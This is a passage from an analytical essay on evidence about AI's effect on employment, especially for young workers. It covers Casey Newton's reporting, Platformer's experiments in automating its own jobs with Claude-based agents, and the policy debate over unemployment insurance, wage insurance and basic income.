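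Over the full period to June 2026, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did about 18 points worse than those in the least exposed fifth. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to 9 points. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes some of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

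Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, the effect would barely show in national figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of workers that age in the paper's sample were in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point difference in growth for these exposed young workers comes to about 0.9% of all jobs, so Yale's finding and Stanford's can both be right.

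### Unemployment among exposed workers

In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *What is really happening to jobs?*, Neale Mahoney, Karsen Wahal and the former BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer looked at unemployment instead. They found that since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and slightly more, 0.85 points, among the least exposed. They concluded that the labour market was softening generally and that AI's effect on total employment was probably small.

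Anthropic's Peter McCrory reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a different measure of exposure, based on the tasks people actually use Claude to automate rather than those AI could do in principle. As Lichtenberg reported, unemployment had not risen more among workers with many such tasks than among everyone else. McCrory didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. He noted that no occupation in the government's database has all its tasks handled by Claude and, like Levie, he thought complex work still needed human oversight.

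McCrory's employer would benefit from reassuring people about AI, but he was also contradicting its chief executive's most famous prediction. He agreed that hiring of young people into jobs highly exposed to AI had weakened.

Both comparisons miss graduates who have never worked, because government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. If AI mainly prevents people from getting a first job, unemployment among "exposed workers" is a poor measure of the effect.

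Two other measures come closer. Economists at the Dallas Fed calculated how often young people entering the labour force find work in their first month. That rate had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023 for the jobs most exposed to AI, but had held steady for the least exposed. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), published in September, sorts people by what they studied, so it can include graduates who never found a job in their field. Among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell 5 percentage points and earnings fell 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

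### Other explanations for weak junior hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR cites two papers which found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to decline between those dates. AI can't have caused that part of the decline, and early ChatGPT was too limited to have done much in the months after its release. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues added their broadest set of controls and found that the losses became statistically significant only in 2024.

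Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for what happened later. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, also tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for this sensitivity left the 18-point gap unchanged. But the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rates before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make physical goods. It could easily miss the effect on software firms that depend on investors' money, which was the example Edwards gave Newton.

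A second possibility is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting the mistake. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, had risen about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall look like a correction, but that was complete by November 2022, and the other 17 need a different explanation. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations makes little difference to the result.

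Edwards's own explanation was that employers can demand more experience when many people are applying. There is good evidence that the job market is weak for young people generally. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over three years both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) found that hiring of teenagers was slowing even in sectors AI hardly affects.

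This explains why young people are struggling, but not why those in exposed jobs have fallen behind others of the same age. One answer is that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later and suffer when hiring slows. Yet the Stanford economists found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and the Dallas Fed economists concluded from past business cycles that the pattern was not typical of a downturn. If the weak labour market was the cause, a recovery should help these workers. In late September, Berger (2026) wrote in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that the labour market was regaining momentum.

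Remote work is another possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI, since it makes beginners harder to train. The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that remote work accounts for the fall. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to reproduce this result with ADP's records and still found an effect of AI exposure. Nobody has yet shown which data set gives the better answer.

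Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a survey of this research, describes two studies that compare firms by their use of AI and reach conflicting results. In the US, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but it was no worse at firms that encouraged the use of AI. These comparisons can mislead because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that is already restructuring may buy AI and stop hiring juniors for the same reason.

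### Layoff announcements and AI-washing

Companies often cite AI when they announce job cuts, but some are AI-washing, or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. Edwards told Platformer that a company might be hopeful about AI, overstaffed since the pandemic and nervous about the economy at once, then mention only AI in the press release because shareholders like that reason best. She doubted that companies always know the real reason themselves. SIEPR adds that some firms cut staff to free up cash for AI investment. Those layoffs happen because of AI, even though it hasn't taken over the workers' tasks.

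Adding up announcements can also give too low a figure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) notes that companies have reasons to under-report AI layoffs as well as exaggerate them. Announcements leave out the posts a company never fills, like the ones Clara Shih stopped advertising at Meta. They also leave out people who lose their jobs because a competitor used AI more successfully, and any new jobs that AI creates.

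Firms surveyed directly report much less effect on jobs than the announcements imply. In Census Bureau data cited by SIEPR, only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and equal numbers reported gains and losses.

### The Solow paradox

Newton also asked Edwards about the Solow paradox. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In his July column, Newton wrote that economists were mystified by how AI could be eliminating many jobs without a measurable gain in productivity. If machines were replacing workers while firms produced as much as before, output per worker would rise. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break in the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

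This is good evidence against large job losses so far. If unemployment had risen from 4.2% to 10% because AI was doing the work, about 6% fewer people would be producing the same output, and the jump in productivity would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence against the Stanford finding about young workers. Producing the same output with 0.9% fewer jobs after three and a half years would raise productivity growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which ordinary fluctuations could hide.

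AI may still have a large effect despite the paradox. Firms bought personal computers in the 1980s, but the economic gains didn't appear until the late 1990s, after firms had also bought new software, retrained their staff and reorganised. AI is at an early stage by comparison. SIEPR reports that about 20% of US firms use it by the Census Bureau's count, and most of those use it narrowly.

Experiments already show large gains on individual tasks. In one call centre, an AI assistant helped staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. Novices resolved 30% more, while the most skilled agents didn't improve. But in ADP's records, young customer service workers are among those whose employment has fallen noticeably, even though AI's help to novices might have led employers to hire more of them.

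## How seriously does Newton take forecasts of job loss, and what does he want done?

At the start of 2026, Newton used Anthropic's AI programming tool to build a personal website, a job he had never managed to do well himself. He described this in a January Platformer column, *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer*. His partner had installed the tool on his computer. Newton, who isn't a programmer, typed what he wanted in plain English and had a working prototype within a couple of minutes. Over the next hour he added an animated loading screen, a feed of his recent posts and lists of stories that update themselves. He then cancelled his Squarespace account, which had cost him almost $200 a year. About a year earlier, Roose had used AI to make Newton an app for maintaining his hot tub, but Newton gave up on it within days.

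Newton wrote that he felt great about the site and "terrible for professional website builders". His own case is a mild example of the harm, because he had used Squarespace's templates for more than a decade and so stopped paying a software company, not a designer. But a small firm that pays a designer for a simple site could easily make the same choice.

### Could a chatbot do a junior job at Platformer?

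In February, Newton's newsletter, Platformer, tried AI on one of its own entry-level jobs. In *The reporter who tried to replace herself with a bot*, Ella Markianos described trying to automate her work as a fellow there. She helps write Following, a section that explains a news story and collects prominent people's online comments about it. She spent 20 hours building an agent based on Claude, which she named Claudella. She gave it a style guide, many examples and strict rules about sources, and connected it to the apps the staff use.

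On its first day, the agent asked for a document she had already sent, then stopped working when its prepaid credit ran out. Its second draft missed important information because the agent had skipped every link the staff had marked as used. The third draft impressed Lindsey Choo, who writes Following with her.

The next day Markianos showed Newton two versions of an item about Elon Musk merging his companies, one by her and Choo and one by the agent, and asked him which was which. He guessed correctly. Markianos thought the agent's version was recognizable from the part that explains why the story matters, where the agent wrote seven earnest sentences and she wrote three. The agent also sometimes linked to articles that didn't support its claims, even though the claims were true.

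A single guess is weak evidence, because chance alone would make it right half the time and Newton knows her writing well. A recognisable machine version can still be usable, and many employers would accept a wordy brief that took two minutes to produce.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that same week, so Markianos compared it with the old model in a blind test. The new model clearly won, although about half of its piece needed cutting. "In important ways, Claudella can do my job," she concluded. Newton called her "irreplaceable" in an editor's note and said the job was hers for as long as she wanted it. That promise protects her job regardless of what the software can do, but few junior workers have one like it.

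AI also threatens Newton's own work. According to thehuman2ai's *How Casey Newton is restructuring a newsletter for the AI era* (2026), he wrote in April that AI agents were replacing his link roundups and that chatbots were eroding news analysis. He planned to reorganise Platformer around the remaining work.

In August, Markianos reported in Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* that she had tried a newer model, Claude Fable 5, on Newton's job. She gave it nearly six years of Platformer posts, every edit he had made to her articles and almost a year of staff chat. Newton accepted the model's first pitch. The model broke down partway through the story, as Claudella had, but with some help it wrote a column she thought was pretty good. It made a factual error in about half its columns.

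The agent was worse at editing. Markianos estimated that about 95% of Newton's comments on her drafts were helpful, compared with 30% of the agent's. But the agent commented so quickly that its useful comments were still worth having, and she expected to use AI for some of the editing Newton had done for her. Newton therefore stands to lose a few tasks but keep his job, while someone who only edits other people's drafts would be at greater risk.

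### Why Newton distrusts reassurance

When Newton introduced his podcast series in Platformer in May, he was still asking whether jobs were disappearing or just changing, and whether this was another hype cycle. By June he had a clearer argument. He told Kinder in a Platformer interview that exponential change explained "85 percent of the uncertainty" about AI and jobs. Someone who finds that today's model can't do their job has learned little about whether next year's can. Newton used the phrase "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do. If the technology improves fast enough, he said, this boundary will move past a "staggering" number of tasks, and at some point that "probably tips over into a full job".

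Kinder said her anxiety had grown as she watched the charts from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR gives a model tasks that would take a skilled person different amounts of time, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. After another year at that rate, it would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

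Newton is right, then, that a judgement about AI goes out of date quickly. It is less clear that employment will change as fast. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that are easy to check, and somebody has to check the work of a model that fails half the time. The effect on jobs has also grown much more slowly than the models' abilities. In the Stanford payroll data, the gap for young workers in exposed jobs widened by only four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. Companies may be slow to adopt AI, in which case larger losses could still come, or the last part of the work may be as hard to automate as Levie thinks.

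If exponential change makes the future impossible to predict, that is also a reason to doubt confident forecasts of job loss, including Amodei's. But Newton mostly uses the argument to justify preparing, and people can sensibly prepare for something they think is only fairly likely.

Newton also argues that technology companies now have a reason to calm people down. At the end of June, Axios (2026) reported that several AI chief executives had softened their statements about job loss shortly before the expected stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, and as consumers were growing more hostile to AI. The timing fits Newton's suspicion, but it also fits Altman's explanation that the job losses he expected hadn't arrived.

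Companies also want to sell AI to employers, which gives them a reason to say it will save on staff. Newton made this point in July, when he noted that executives are more excited about AI than their employees and asked whether those executives would be as excited if they didn't expect it to lower labour costs. A company can tell voters that jobs are safe and tell customers that they will save on staff, so neither claim deserves much weight without data.

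### "Blinking yellow"

Newton first described the warning signs as "blinking yellow" in early July, in Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*. The column was mostly about public anger over data centres and the rising price of computers. He wrote that there was clearly no jobs crisis, since unemployment had stayed at 4.3% for three months and hiring had beaten expectations in May. But technology companies were now citing AI more than any other reason for job cuts. New Stanford figures also showed that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8% a year.

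The figures for young workers are better evidence than those job cuts because, as Newton noted in the same column, companies may be blaming AI for some cuts they made for other reasons.

Newton gave his full position in the mid-July column for Platformer, where he wrote that there was "no jobs crisis to date" but growing evidence that AI was beginning to erode work, especially at entry level. He called the data mediocre and listed interest rates, pandemic overhiring and remote work as other possible causes. Employers were still hiring senior software developers, but he asked what would happen if AI learned to do their tasks too. He sounded more worried in Platformer's *The man who tried 200 to-do apps has some advice about AI*, where he introduced a follow-up podcast series about staying productive and mentioned the risk that huge numbers of jobs "might soon go away".

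Newton's mid-July column responded to *We Must Act Now*, a short public statement about AI and the economy. Its signers wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They thought this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The risks they listed included large-scale job displacement, and the benefits included higher living standards. They urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to steer AI so that it complements people. Newton counted more than 200 signers, including Nobel laureates and executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nusca (2026), in *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement*, gave a slightly lower count.

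Newton admitted that the statement could seem bland, but he took it seriously because of who had signed it, notably Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, two MIT economists who won the Nobel prize in 2024 and had been prominent AI sceptics. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped to organise it, told the New York Times that there had been "a notable change in the profession". Brynjolfsson also leads the Stanford research that supplied Newton's figures on young workers, so the statement and those figures are not entirely independent evidence.

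In Constellation Research's *The "We Must Act Now" AI Job Displacement Letter Is Mostly Alarm-Ringing* (2026), the analyst Larry Dignan objected to the letter's hedging with words like "could" and "may". This is fair, because a sceptic can sign a statement about what might happen without expecting it to happen. Dignan also thought it was too early to build guardrails around an unproven transformation. That is less convincing, because laws can take so long to pass. Edwards told Newton that when Congress finally passed the big reforms of the Great Depression, people complained that the country had needed an unemployment system 25 years earlier.

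Newton set the statement beside a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists from the previous month. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three expected growth, so most did not share the alarm about a net loss. But even with no net change, millions of people could lose good jobs while others find worse ones, much as in Kinder's messy middle. Newton also thought it notable that China had declined to set a numerical target for new urban jobs over the next five years, for the first time since the 1990s, though he offered no evidence that AI was the reason.

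By late August Newton was more certain about what was causing the job losses. In the last episode of his podcast, published in Platformer, he told Clara Shih that the overall numbers still looked mostly okay, but that for the early losses in exposed and entry-level jobs, "we do seem to have isolated AI as the variable". This goes further than the evidence, because differences in education may explain part of the Stanford gap and the within-firm result has weakened.

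Newton predicted that in a year there would be "more people in more pain", assuming AI keeps improving. His forecast is more modest than Amodei's and includes no number, so even a small further fall in young people's employment might seem to confirm it.

In the autumn Newton wrote more about other dangers. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) is about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. He accepted that AI companies were flawed messengers who could be accused of marketing and of trying to shape regulation in their favour, but thought people should take their warnings seriously anyway. That argument could also apply to Amodei's warning about jobs.

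In October, Newton and Roose (2026) called their shared approach "AI realism" in *Introducing Machine Gods*. Newsroom America's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) reported that they placed themselves between people who think language models are fundamentally limited and people who want to develop AI as fast as possible. They mentioned public anxiety about job loss, but said that journalism that offers only panic can leave people hopeless. *Introducing Machine Gods* fits well with Newton's July column, but it is weaker evidence of his own view because he wrote it with Roose, and the two say they don't agree on everything.

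OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics prompted another column in Platformer, which warned in the subtitle of an "identity crisis for mathematicians" and asked, "Who's next?" People can have an identity crisis without losing their jobs. Markianos had described something similar in August, when she wrote that she wanted readers to value her analysis because it was good, rather than because a human had written it.

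### The policies Newton thinks worth considering

Newton wants the government to have a plan before the warning signs become severe. He described several ideas from Edwards and Kinder as "worth consideration" but did not endorse them.

Edwards would rebuild unemployment insurance. In her interview for Platformer, she said the US system was designed for factory workers in the 1920s. Each state runs its own, it covers employees but not the self-employed, and payments usually stop after six months. Workers effectively need their former employer's permission to claim, and an employer that gives it then pays higher taxes. She would replace this with three benefits:

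- a short, generous payment that almost anyone could get by walking into an unemployment office;
- a medium-length payment that people would have to reapply for, with counselling and information about the job market;
- a long-term programme for people who still can't find work, which could help them train as nurses or teachers, start a small business or move to where the jobs are.

Newton had never heard anyone propose paying people to move, and thought it sounded very reasonable. A big advantage of Edwards's system is that nobody would have to prove that AI took their job. Edwards asked Newton whether he would act differently if 7.5 million people had lost their jobs rather than 7 million.

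Kinder wants wage insurance for older workers, who find it harder to change careers. Covering the people she worries about most could be expensive. If a scheme replaced half the pay lost by the engineer who now drives for Uber, it would pay him more than $80,000 a year, over twice what he earns from driving, so it would probably need a cap. The big AI labs are paying for a $500 million programme to test wage insurance, among other ideas.

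Wage insurance also does nothing for graduates who have never earned a wage, the group where Newton sees the most damage. For them, Kinder proposes a workforce reinvestment fund. Sectors that cut young workers would pay into it and get their money back only by offering white-collar apprenticeships. Mallory McMorrow has made the idea part of her Senate campaign in Michigan, and Kinder says David Autor's polling found it "wildly popular".

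Deciding who should pay is difficult because a software company that hires fewer beginners due to high interest rates looks much the same from outside as one that has given beginners' work to Claude. If the market still doesn't produce enough good jobs, Kinder thinks the government may have to create some itself, perhaps by paying people to work on social problems.

Newton also welcomed what he described as bipartisan support for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that AI companies would pay for. He didn't say how much they should pay or who would receive the money. Edwards is sceptical of charging particular companies, because she thinks they will get out of paying and be "quite slippery doing so". She would rather raise corporate income tax and the estate tax, and strengthen unions. Her objection also applies to Kinder's fund.

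### The argument over basic income

Newton left UBI off his July list, and both women argued against it on his podcast. Kinder was responding to people in San Francisco who want to give everyone a cheque large enough to replace a software engineer's salary. If the government did that while most jobs still needed doing, she asked, why would anyone keep policing the streets or working in hospitals? "You've just destroyed the labor market," she said. She would accept full income replacement in a world where nobody works.

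Edwards mainly objects that cash doesn't solve the underlying problems. Child care costs $24,000 a year, so a basic income of $10,000 wouldn't make it affordable, and it wouldn't fix the health-care system either. She doesn't want to spend so much on "the salve as opposed to the cure". She also suspects that AI executives like basic income because it would buy workers off without giving them any power.

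Kinder's objection is decisive against a very large payment. Giving each of the country's 170 million workers $200,000 would cost $34 trillion a year, more than the economy produces. The objection is much weaker against a small payment, because a nurse would still earn her full salary on top of it and so have good reason to go to work.

A smaller payment is more open to Edwards's objection and would still be expensive. Paying each of those workers $10,000 a year would cost $1.7 trillion annually, not counting payments to anyone outside the workforce. Amodei's token tax might raise $90 billion, or about $530 per worker.

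Supporters outside the technology industry have a better reply, which Edwards acknowledged. They argue that a basic income would give people the power to change the structures she complains about. Someone with a little money coming in can turn down a bad job or take longer to find a good one. Edwards wants workers to have that power too, but thinks unions and decent public services would provide it more efficiently.

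Shih objects to UBI for a different reason, and disagrees about it with Andrew Yang, her foundation's founding adviser. She thinks people need a sense of purpose as well as a living wage, and suggests that local volunteering might provide some of that purpose. Her objection is a reason to supplement UBI rather than reject it.

Edwards's unemployment system would help people who are out of work more per dollar than a basic income would, because the money would go only to them. But unlike a basic income, it wouldn't help people who keep their jobs and lose pay, as Kinder fears will happen when AI lets untrained staff perform ultrasound scans.
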